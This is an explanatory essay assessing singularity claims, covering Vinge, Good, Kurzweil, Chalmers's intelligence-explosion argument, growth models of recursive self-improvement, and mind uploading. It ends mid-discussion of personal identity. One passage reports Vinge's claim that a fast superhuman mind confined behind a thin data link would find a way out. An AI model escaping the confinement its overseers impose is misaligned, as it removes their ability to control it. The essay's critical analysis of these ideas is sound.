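# Would a technological singularity change the nature of mind and reality? The claims and the case against them

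## What is claimed, and what would count as a fundamental change

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which minds more capable than humans drive progress so fast that earlier expectations no longer hold. These minds might be computers, networks of people and machines, or humans with improved brains. Writers on the subject disagree about nearly everything else, including what the word means. Some expect a faster and richer version of the present world. Others expect minds of a kind that has never existed, and a few expect those minds to gain control over physical law. Sceptics reply that we should expect, at most, larger and faster versions of familiar things, governed by the same physics.

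### From von Neumann to Vinge

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, often because its value goes to infinity. The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first to apply the word to history. In a 1958 tribute, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. Ulam's account does not mention machines more intelligent than people.

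In 1965 I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and Good called the resulting feedback loop an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought that one would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, but none was. His argument leaves open whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. Sandberg (2009) later reviewed growth models that bear on this question.

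Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, connected the word "singularity" with intelligent machines. In *Technological Singularity*, a lecture for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that are "awake" and superhumanly capable, large networks that reach the same state together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He thought von Neumann had been talking about ordinary progress, which alone would produce only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

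He based his expectation of so large a break on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests solutions on living animals over many generations. Humans can model the world in their heads and test actions there first, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would open a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. The analogy is suggestive, but human thought differs from natural selection in how it works as well as in its speed. A machine that merely ran human-style simulations faster would differ from human thought only in speed.

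In his notes for a later lecture, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), Vinge explained the mathematical analogy as a place where some regularity is lost. He never meant that anything would become infinite. Others have used the term even more loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", while describing the transition as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. His usage is closer to von Neumann's acceleration than to Vinge's break.

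### Faster minds and different minds

Vinge drew his most useful distinction while arguing about whether people could keep a superhuman machine safely locked up. If you were confined to your house, he wrote, with only a thin data link to masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, you would surely find a way out over some years of your own time. He used the term "weak superhumanity" for this form of superintelligence, a human-like mind that simply runs much faster.

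In a 1998 email discussion, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a design for a mechanical computer the size of a sugar cube with a million times the processing power of a human brain. If engineers could run an upload on it, meaning a mind made by copying the functional structure of a brain onto a computer, the upload would live through more than two thousand subjective years in one day. Moss (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, objected that chaotic processes seem to matter in the brain and that computers simulate such processes badly. If he was right, engineers might be unable to build the upload, but a working one would still be a human mind with a great deal of time.

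Vinge uses "strong superhumanity" to mean a mind that differs from ours in more than speed. He admitted that he could not say precisely what such a mind would be like, but he illustrated the distinction by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed and asking, "would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" The implied answer is no, because the dog would only have more dog thoughts. Alexander Chislenko made the same point about hardware. If engineers can model a small insect's intelligence today, and in forty years have a million times the memory and speed, they will only get a lot of very fast insects.

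Vinge proposed some features of strong superhumanity. Strongly superhuman minds would communicate at much higher bandwidths than speech, and they might copy or merge parts of a self as a problem required. He also thought the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity, though many speculations seemed to be based on the weak form.

The dog example gives good reason to think that some kinds of mind cannot become others just by running faster. It gives no reason to think that humans are in the dog's position, with a large range of insights permanently out of reach. That would require an argument about human minds in particular. Weak superhumanity might also matter less than the size of the speedup suggests. The philosopher Max More pointed out that a superfast human intelligence would still have to run experiments and wait for the results,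 would still need the cooperation of slower minds, and would have the same limited imagination as before. He thought that millions of them working together would produce impressively fast improvements, but no radical discontinuity.

### The 1998 symposium

Chislenko and More were writing for a symposium that remains one of the better critical debates about the singularity. The economist Robin Hanson had noticed that conversations about the idea wandered so widely that nobody examined any one version of it, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version alone. Hanson (1998), in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, asked for comments of up to 1,500 words. Thirteen people responded, and Vinge answered each of them. An open debate followed from 6 to 20 September 1998 on the Extropians email list, a meeting place for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to surpass human biological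 limits. Selections were published fifteen years later in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013), where Hanson records the number of invitations and responses.

One contributor, the novelist and critic Damien Broderick, reported an attempt by Anders Sandberg to sort out what people meant by the word. Sandberg had found three meanings:

- The transcension: people change, by augmentation or uploading, into something completely different and unknowable.
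- The inflexion point: progress follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the place where the steep climb begins to slow.
- The prediction horizon: a date beyond which observers cannot predict or understand much of what is going on.

These claims are very different. An inflexion point is almost the opposite of a runaway. Broderick remarked that if a prediction horizon looks like a transcension to us, that is only a side-effect of our ignorance. Only a transcension would involve a change in the nature of anything, and some writers include far more in it than new minds. Broderick listed spacetime engineering, the creation of "budded" universes and the wholesale rewriting of the laws of physics, which the Australian transhumanist Mitchell Porter had collectively named "the Vastening".

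Sandberg thought the transcension was the most dangerous of his three meanings because it is so overwhelming. Discussions of it tend to end with the remark that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards, much as a believer might end one with the will of God. Vinge, who did most to spread the idea of a singularity, replied in 1998 that the prediction horizon was part of what he had wanted to convey. He did not expect that superhumans could work out first causes or compute effectively with infinite numbers, so he was not promising new physics. He put such things in a different category of progress, though they no longer seemed starkly impossible to him.

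Eliezer Yudkowsky, still in his teens, was less reserved. He argued in his contribution that people go wrong by asking how the singularity will alter our world, because the question relies on all our default assumptions. He wrote that these assumptions ultimately rest on "evolution, the macroscopic laws of physics, or mortal game theory", and that "None of these principles survive."

He argued that deliberate design by a superintelligence would override whatever evolution had determined. Macroscopic physics would disappear, he thought, because it is wasteful. A basketball in flight uses an enormous number of quantum-scale elements, each of which could be computing something, to carry out one simple integral. A superintelligence would replace the ball with a simulated one and keep the leftover computing power. He offered only questions about game theory, such as whether there would still be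 conflicting goals, limited resources, or more than one agent.

Read literally, this claim is smaller than it sounds. The matter that runs the simulated basketball obeys the same quantum physics as the matter in the old one. The law that disappears is an effective law, a regularity that holds at some scale or in some conditions and follows from deeper laws. Similarly, if only one agent is left, game theory's theorems about competing agents have nothing to apply to, but they are still true.

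Yudkowsky later changed his views, mostly about whether the singularity would be good, though he still expects it to be enormous. In 1998 he answered "Yes" to the question of whether it would be a good thing. He said that a superintelligence would be better placed than humans to deduce the ultimate good and act on it, and that his own first allegiance was to the singularity and not to humanity. He came to reject the assumption that great intelligence brings good goals with it. By the time Goertzel (2015) compared his thinking with Bostrom's warnings about existential risk, Yudkowsky had long been arguing that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could wipe out humanity. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

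### Kurzweil's universe that wakes up

The best-known version of the large claim comes from outside the symposium, in the inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs according to where information is stored and processed. In the first four, this happens in physics and chemistry, then in DNA, then in brains, then in technology. In the fifth, where he places the singularity, human intelligence merges with the technology it has made. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth until it saturates the matter and energy around it, and the universe "wakes up".

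Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps the six epochs in the same order and still predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. It places the present near the end of the fourth epoch. In the sixth, when the universe "wakes up", ordinary matter is converted into "computronium", matter that computes as densely as physics allows. This too would be a rearrangement of matter under existing laws, though an enormous one.

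Kurzweil's evidence is an exponential trend in technological progress, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical account, presents him as treating the trend as proof that the singularity is inevitable, and quotes his forecast that by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with machines. But even if the trend holds, it only measures the amount of computing power. The claim that the universe will become awake also assumes that the right computation is enough to make a mind, which no graph of computing power can show.

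### Unpredictable, or different in kind

Most writing on the singularity conflates two claims, that nobody can foresee what happens after it and that what happens then is different in kind from anything before. Bostrom's contribution to the symposium does the most to separate them. He found three distinct ideas in the word "singularity", which he called Verticality (extremely rapid technological development), Superintelligence (the creation of minds beyond the human level) and Unpredictability. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom was not at all sure that Unpredictability would hold even if the other two did.

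Bostrom noted that unpredictability is a very strong thesis. It means that nothing can be known about the later world. Anyone convinced of it would have no reason to try to steer events, because no present action would have foreseeable results. Bostrom then offered some predictions. A superintelligence would probably start a wave of colonisation spreading into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, we could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. And since people will build the first superintelligence, or become it, their values may shape what follows. Anyone who knew the builders' values could predict that the world would settle into whatever arrangement of matter best served those values.

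The last prediction is the boldest, and it assumes that the builders get what they intended. Bostrom acknowledged that a mistake could leave the machine with values nobody had chosen. But his main point does not depend on this prediction. Some forecasts rest on very general facts about goals and resources, and those facts might hold for minds very different from ours. *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997) had proposed a new type of philosophy whose aim is prediction.

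Conversely, an event can be unpredictable without being new in kind. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* describes what the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell called "singular points", such as a rock that frost has loosened and left balanced on a mountainside, a spark that sets a forest on fire, or a word that starts a war. At such points an imperceptible difference decides the outcome, which makes prediction impossible, but the rock obeys the same mechanics as any other falling rock.

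In an open debate, the programmer Hal Finney gave an example of the opposite case (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). A butterfly has no understanding of people, but its instincts treat them as large animals to avoid, and this prediction is fairly successful in the terms that matter to a butterfly. Creatures of very different kinds can sometimes anticipate one another at a coarse level.

Defining the singularity by unpredictability also makes it relative to the observer, as Bostrom (1997) pointed out in *Re: Black Goo*. If he found a way to make one meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, the singularity would not occur for him, even with runaway feedback and explosive growth in computing power. Whether a singularity occurs would then depend more on what the forecaster can predict than on what happens in the world.

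Vinge weakened his claim under this pressure. His core position, he wrote, was that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, which would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. His intuition still favoured the stronger word "unknowable", but he said that a more level-headed view seemed increasingly plausible to him. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, found little to object to in the milder phrase, granted that radically different styles of cognition were possible, and turned to the question of timing. Nine days later he gave up in some exasperation, complaining that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans.

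In a late post, Vinge explained why he preferred "singularity" to "horizon", and his reasons had little to do with forecasting. He agreed that a person who became superhuman might see only a horizon that kept receding. But "horizon" suggests that the same traveller arrives at the other side, and a large or fast enough change puts that in doubt. He gave the example of a human embryo becoming a child. One could call the child an enhanced embryo, but the term hardly covers what has happened. The example is good, perhaps better than Vinge intended, because it also shows that the outcome of a great change can be predicted in outline.

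### Four degrees of change

Porter suggested to the symposium that people collect all the singularity scenarios, find the assumptions that separate them, and give each assumption its own axis. One such axis is how deep the change goes. None of the writers above uses the following scale, but it sorts their claims without relying on what anyone can predict.

| Degree | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
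| 1. More of what exists | Speed, number or size | A human-like mind that runs a million times faster |
| 2. A new kind of mind | How a mind works, or what it can think or experience | A mind that divides into parts to suit a problem and merges again afterwards |
| 3. Designed surroundings on unchanged physics | The world that minds live in and the regularities they meet there | A simulated landscape in which objects fall upwards |
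| 4. Changed physical law | The deepest laws themselves | The rewriting of physics in Porter's Vastening |

A change of the second, third or fourth degree counts as fundamental. "More of what exists" does not, however large the increase. For example, a world economy that doubled every month would upend every human life, but it would still count as "more of what exists".

Whether designed surroundings count as a reality is open to dispute. Someone who had only ever lived in the landscape where things fall upward would learn a different physics from ours, while an engineer outside it would see an ordinary machine drawing power. Both descriptions are true, and the dispute is over which one determines what is real for the inhabitant.

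The line between more of the same and a new kind of mind is also hard to draw. Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen commentators, thought that people had crossed it long ago without noticing. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747, and companies already use language, money and law to combine human minds into organisations that do what no individual could. He thought direct links between brains would transform individual lives but, above the individual level, would mostly make an existing process more efficient. Vinge partly agreed. He speculated that a superhuman might have a self-aware part no deeper than a human's, with extraordinarily good "intuition" supplied by the processes beneath it. One rough test is to imagine the new mind slowed to human pace. If a patient person with enough time and paper could then do whatever it does, and nothing in its experience or sense of self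 differs from ours, the change was one of quantity.

The most extreme change would be to physical law itself, which the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford ruled out. He told the symposium that those who pass through the singularity may go beyond our conceptual horizon, but they will still have to contend with the laws of the universe and will not fly faster than light. Vinge answered that some barriers people regard as immutable may turn out to be misconceptions. He may be right, but a civilisation that discovers a supposed law to be false has corrected its physics, not changed how the universe behaves.

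## Whether runaway self-improvement could carry minds far enough

Most of the larger claims about the singularity assume minds far beyond the human level. Most people who make these claims expect machines to design such minds, with each generation building a more capable one. I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the first ultraintelligent machine. His confidence depends on an assumption about how much a designer's ability improves as its intelligence increases. If that assumption is wrong, the process could stop not far above the level where it began.

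### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with explicit premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for machine intelligence of at least average human level, "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. The argument goes:

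1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban on the research, or a machine that is not motivated to create a successor. Chalmers thought that the unwillingness of people or machines was the most likely thing to prevent an explosion.

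He argues that there will be AI because the brain appears to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to simulate any machine closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some foresight, ought to produce it faster.

The step from AI to AI+ requires a method of making minds that engineers can easily improve. Biological reproduction is the standard way to make a human-level mind, but Chalmers remarks that improving the act of reproduction would not turn the babies into geniuses. Copying brains more accurately would not make the copies cleverer either. But programmers can improve almost any program, and they can improve a learning algorithm or let it learn for longer.

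The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that when a designer becomes more intelligent, the best machine it can design becomes more intelligent in the same proportion. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis holds, that machine can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and after 49 generations the newest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who started. If each gain is instead half the previous one (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the machines keep improving forever but never become more than about 21% more intelligent than those people.

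Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument. He replied that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in results. He suggested that Alan Turing differed from an average person by a relatively small amount, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing of importance. He added that designers need not improve things gradually, because they may see a promising design quite different from the current one and move directly to it.

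The Turing example is weak. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that it comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries remained to be made. A sceptic can accept that proportionality held then and deny that it would hold through dozens of generations. Thorstad also objects that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, and it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

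### What 26 commentators made of it

The argument drew 26 commentaries, which Chalmers sorted by attitude in *The Singularity: A Reply*. About four endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, about eleven leaned that way or at least discussed the possibility sympathetically, three were mildly sceptical, and about seven were thoroughly sceptical. He did not place the remaining commentary, by the philosopher Richard Brown, which was mainly about consciousness. This was hardly a representative sample of expert opinion, and only three of the seven thorough sceptics engaged with his premises in detail. None of the 26 concentrated on the proportionality thesis, although Chalmers thought that the success of his argument might largely depend on it.

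The computer scientist Drew McDermott came closest when he objected that a series of improvements, each exponentially smaller than the last, will approach a limit, as in the 21% example. Chalmers answered that his own argument requires every step to be at least a fixed minimum size, so the series cannot converge. That is correct, but McDermott can still ask why every machine should be able to produce a step that large, and Chalmers has to answer with the proportionality thesis.

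Chalmers's fallback argument was that speed and numbers alone could do a great deal, even if human thinking were already close to the best possible. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years, and said it would be at least as far above us as a human is above a dog. The gap in power might be that large, but the being would still have only what Vinge called weak superhumanity, because each of its thoughts could have occurred to a physicist at Los Alamos.

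He also relayed a parody of Good's argument by a teacher in one of his audiences. Suppose we teach someone to surpass all existing teachers. Teachers also train other teachers, so this superteacher could produce even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who teach 10% better, and brain capacity limits them all. Machine design may well be different, since a designer can enlarge the machine. But Good's reasoning has the same form in both cases, so any difference has to come from facts about machines.

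### Growth that reaches infinity

Mathematical models of the explosion usually let A stand for the capability of AI systems and make its growth depend on A itself:

dA/dt = kA^r

The constant k sets the pace, and the exponent r measures the returns to capability. r is 1 if doubling A doubles the rate of progress, and greater than 1 if doubling A more than doubles it. The table starts each case at A = 1, with k = 1 per year.

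| r | Type of growth | After 0.9 years | After 0.99 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 1.9 | 1.99 | 6 |
| ½ | Quadratic | 2.1 | 2.2 | 12 |
| 1 | Exponential | 2.5 | 2.7 | 148 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 10 | 100 | No value: infinite at 1 year |

When r is 2, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t). Any r above 1 gives a curve that becomes vertical at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. When r is 2, doubling from any level A takes 1/(2A) years, so the first doubling takes six months, the next takes three, and the one after that takes about six weeks. Above A = 26, each doubling must take less than a week. From A = 1,000, it must take less than four and a half hours, and in that time the machines have to design, build and test successors twice as capable as themselves.

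The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord thinks such models go wrong by treating improvement as continuous, when machines improve in steps. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the duration of one trip round the feedback loop the "generation time". Suppose the generation time is one year and r = 2, so that each year A increases by A². If A starts at 1, it reaches 2 after one year, when the continuous curve becomes infinite. It then rises to 6, 42 and 1,806, and after five years it is over three million. This growth is very fast, but A is finite at every date.

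A finite number of finite steps cannot add up to infinity, however large the steps are. A true singularity therefore needs infinitely many generations in a finite time, so the time per generation must approach zero. Ord proves that it must also fall quickly enough to keep the total time finite. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total time grows without limit and no singularity occurs. Infinitely many generations fit into one year if the nth takes 1/2ⁿ years, and a singularity then follows even if every generation adds only the same fixed amount.

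People can easily mistake a shrinking doubling time for a shrinking generation time. In the yearly example, each generation takes one year, but the doubling time falls towards zero because each year contains more and more doublings.

Continuous growth can also be faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity. Ord's example is dA/dt = A log A, which makes A grow as a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent is growing exponentially. Starting from 2, with time in years, A is about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, and it stays finite at every later date. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number, because they learned a little from one another. Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of the singularity, had found an equation of this form more plausible than one with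 a vertical asymptote, or mathematical singularity, because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. The larger claims about new kinds of mind depend more on where growth levels off, and he lists possible limits at very different levels. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments, could lose a game stacked against it, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. A limited supply of matter and energy can support only a limited amount of intelligence. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of the best possible computer, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best program for the same hardware. Training data may lack the information that some skills require. Or the first self-improving system may have a limitation that stops its progress before it reaches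 any of these other limits.

The generation time probably has a minimum as well. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, better training methods take months, and a new scaffold (the software that organises a model's work) may take seconds. But repeatedly redesigning a scaffold without changing the model inside it will soon stop helping. Ord finds it plausible that automation would shorten the generations for a while, making growth faster than exponential, and that growth would then become exponential at machine speed and finally level off.

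### Whether improvements get harder

Robin Hanson made the economic case against a runaway in the 1998 symposium. An engineer who makes himself 1% smarter can find the next 1% sooner, but his intelligence would reach infinity in a finite time only if each gain were no harder to find than the last. Hanson argued that gains get harder to find because sensible engineers make the easiest improvements first. Schools likewise teach the most valuable concepts first, and the value of further schooling eventually falls. His best example was the computer industry, where computers had for decades made engineers much more capable, in effect smarter. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had not sped up, because design problems had got harder at the same time.

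At the same symposium, Max More doubted that human-level machines would quickly become strongly superhuman. He pointed out that human cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to raise it. He thought that even a sudden leap in intelligence would affect the world gradually, because a superintelligence would need money and, like a merely fast mind, would depend on slower minds. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before any apparent gain in productivity. He forecast "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries. This is a strong objection to Vinge's expectation that everything would change within months, but a weak one to the idea that minds will eventually become very different, because a surge that lasted two hundred years could go just as far.

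Thorstad has better evidence than Hanson had that ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and only enormous increases in labour and capital kept Moore's law going. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the remaining fish get harder to catch however good the angler is.

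He adds that one bottleneck can limit a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of it but not the remaining tenth, it becomes at most ten times faster. Past acceleration also doesn't guarantee future acceleration. In 1960, a famous model extrapolated the hyperbolic growth of world population and predicted an infinite population in 2026.

Does growing difficulty rule out an explosion? Economists who study innovation often use an equation introduced by Charles Jones in 1995, which Ord applies to AI:

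dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their individual productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers and β above zero, growth is slower than exponential. But if A is the efficiency of AI systems and those systems do the research, every gain in efficiency lets the same computers run more researchers. L rises in proportion to A, and the total exponent on A, r, becomes 1 + λ − β. Growth is explosive whenever λ is greater than β, even though ideas keep getting harder to find. For example, if λ is 0.8, a β of 0.5 gives r = 1.3 and explosive growth, while a β of 1 gives r = 0.8 and a slowdown.

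This is the best reply to Hanson and Thorstad. Their evidence shows that β is positive, but the outcome depends on whether β is larger than λ, and we cannot determine that from falling research productivity alone. The economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu find something similar for economic growth as a whole, which can be hyperbolic even with quite strong diminishing returns. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, objects that their result depends on some "mammoth assumptions", including that knowledge spilling over from one use to another can fully offset the diminishing returns. The AI version also depends on a large assumption, that machines can replace human researchers throughout the process. If they can do only some of the work, Thorstad's bottleneck still applies.

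Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew 33 million-fold in fifty years, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

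But for games at least, whether progress is linear depends partly on the scale. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, as Ord explains, so when a program's rating rises steadily, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Chalmers conceded that for any measure of intelligence on which his own argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. Neither side can settle the matter from the shape of a curve until they agree on what it should measure.

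### What the measurements show so far

AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, so economists have begun to estimate how strongly AI progress feeds back into itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It is a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion, which they define as capabilities going to infinity in finite time.

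In the basic model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help to find better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. Multiplying the elasticities around the loop gives its strength. The total also includes the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones, which may be helpful (a better starting point) or harmful (fewer easy ideas left). If the total is more than 1, the acceleration sustains itself. If it is less than 1, growth slows unless more researchers or chips are added.

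Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself if a one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they roughly estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents. By this estimate, the loop is currently too weak to sustain itself. But the figure has been rising and would reach the threshold if it grew by two-thirds, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They describe the uncertainty in both the data and the model as vast.

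The speed of recent AI progress does not settle the question. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a reproduction number for AI research, which compares how strongly AI improvements speed up further AI research with how quickly further progress becomes harder. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. The number could rise above 1 before anyone noticed an acceleration. Progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1, for instance because companies are buying more chips.

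Ord is more pessimistic about what such measurements can show. Whether a curve reaches infinity depends on its entire course, and stronger growth in one stretch can offset weak growth in another, so an elasticity measured over a few years is only limited evidence either way. He would like the leading laboratories to report their generation times, which few people now track.

### How much, and what kind

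Even if the loop became strong enough and capability rose a thousandfold, the effect on minds would depend on what A measures. In the version of Jones's equation that explodes, A is computational efficiency, so machine labour multiplies. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion and says that an intelligence explosion has yet to be modelled. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early language model. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match it by a factor of 700. A rose 700-fold on this measure, but the resulting model is no better than GPT-2.

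One widely used measure of AI systems is the time horizon, devised by the research organisation METR. It is the length of the tasks a system can complete, measured by how long they take a human. Ord observes that even an infinite time horizon would show only that a system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. The system might still learn slowly or have little creativity.

Chalmers saw this gap and restated his argument so that it no longer needed a single quantity called intelligence. The new version requires that some capacity, such as programming ability, amplify itself and that the capacities people care about rise with it. He found this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy, though machines good at design might also be good at designing happy machines. Cunningham and colleagues raise a similar worry that AI systems might keep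 getting better at the narrow work of improving AI benchmarks without improving nearly as much at anything else.

The argument establishes only a long series of increases on some scale, and nothing in it requires new faculties to appear along the way. AI++ sounds like a new kind of being because of the mouse comparison, since humans have language, abstract thought and plans for next year, and mice don't. Evolution got from something like a mouse to humans by small changes, so a large enough difference of degree can become a difference in kind, but it need not. Ord's most modest scenario shows how much could happen without a difference in kind. If AI only made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress, which he thinks could be dangerously fast, even though human researchers would have made those discoveries anyway.

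## Minds that can be copied, merged and resized

Rising capability scores are weak evidence of what a mind is like. Vinge's description of strong superhumanity was more specific. He expected that pieces of an ego could be copied and merged, and that self-awareness could "grow or shrink to fit the nature of the problems under consideration". He called these essential features of the singularity. Some of them would only produce more minds like ours, while others might produce a new kind of mind.

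### What each operation would need

The easiest mind to operate on would be an upload, because a computer would hold every part of it as data.

Copying a mind requires a complete record of its state. Making that record from a living brain is an enormous task, but once one upload exists, making another takes only hardware and electricity. Copying breaks the assumption that each person has at most one future. For example, someone who signs a contract today assumes that at most one person next year will remember signing it.

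Speeding up a mind needs faster hardware, and it breaks the assumption that everyone experiences time at the same rate. If a prisoner's mind ran at a million times human speed, a one-year sentence measured by the court's calendar would last a million years in the prisoner's experience. If the court instead measured the year by the prisoner's experience, the sentence would end after about half a minute of the court's time.

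An engineer could copy an uploaded mind without understanding it, but to edit it, for example by removing a fear, the engineer would need to know how the mind stores that fear. Editing would undermine consent, because an employer with access to an upload could make it want the job.

Merging minds is harder still. Suppose two copies of a mind separate on Monday and meet again on Friday. Both have learned things, often by changing the same connections in different ways. Software can combine two people's edits to different paragraphs of a document, but someone has to choose when both have rewritten the same sentence. Memories can't be separated like paragraphs, because each memory involves many connections and each connection serves many memories. If engineers could merge minds anyway, we could no longer assume that every experience belongs to exactly one person.

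A mind can split only if its parts can work alone. Vinge thought that a strongly superhuman mind would probably be a "Society of Mind", the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's phrase, with some very competent components. A mind would resize by merging and splitting, as parts joined it for a hard problem and left afterwards. Merging and splitting both raise doubts about whether we can always count minds in whole numbers.

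Copying a mind or speeding it up would leave it much as it was. A copied person, slowed to human pace, would think and feel like a person. Merging or resizing minds is more likely to produce a new kind of mind, but nobody knows how to do either.

### Whether the copy is you

Suppose that an upload would be conscious, which some philosophers deny. Would it be the person whose brain went into the scanner? Chalmers compares three procedures:

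- Destructive uploading: technicians freeze a brain, slice it, record the neurons and connections in each layer, and load the result into a computer model.
- Gradual uploading: tiny devices attach themselves to neurons, learn to imitate them and take their place one at a time, until a computer does all the processing.
- Nondestructive uploading: a scanner records the brain in enough detail without harming it. No such scanner was on the horizon when Chalmers wrote in 2010.

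A perfect copy has the same qualities as the original, but that doesn't make it the same individual. If Chalmers had a twin who matched him molecule for molecule, someone could kill the twin without killing Chalmers.

He gives one argument for pessimism about uploading and one for optimism. The pessimistic argument starts with a nondestructive scan of a man called Dave, which leaves two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave, and that he keeps the house and the friends. But if DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave lives, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave's brain could turn DigiDave into Dave. Destructive uploading then looks like death followed by the creation of a digital twin.

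Suppose engineers replace 1% of Dave's brain with equivalent circuits every month for a hundred months. No single replacement seems enough to kill him, so he apparently survives the whole process. The engineers could also make the same replacements over hours, minutes or seconds, and it is hard to say what speed would be fatal. By this reasoning, Dave would survive even if they replaced everything at once.

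The two conclusions contradict each other. Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages matter. If a ship's owner replaces its planks one by one, it remains the same ship, but a new ship built to the same plan is a duplicate. The optimist's best reply draws on a case Derek Parfit discussed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

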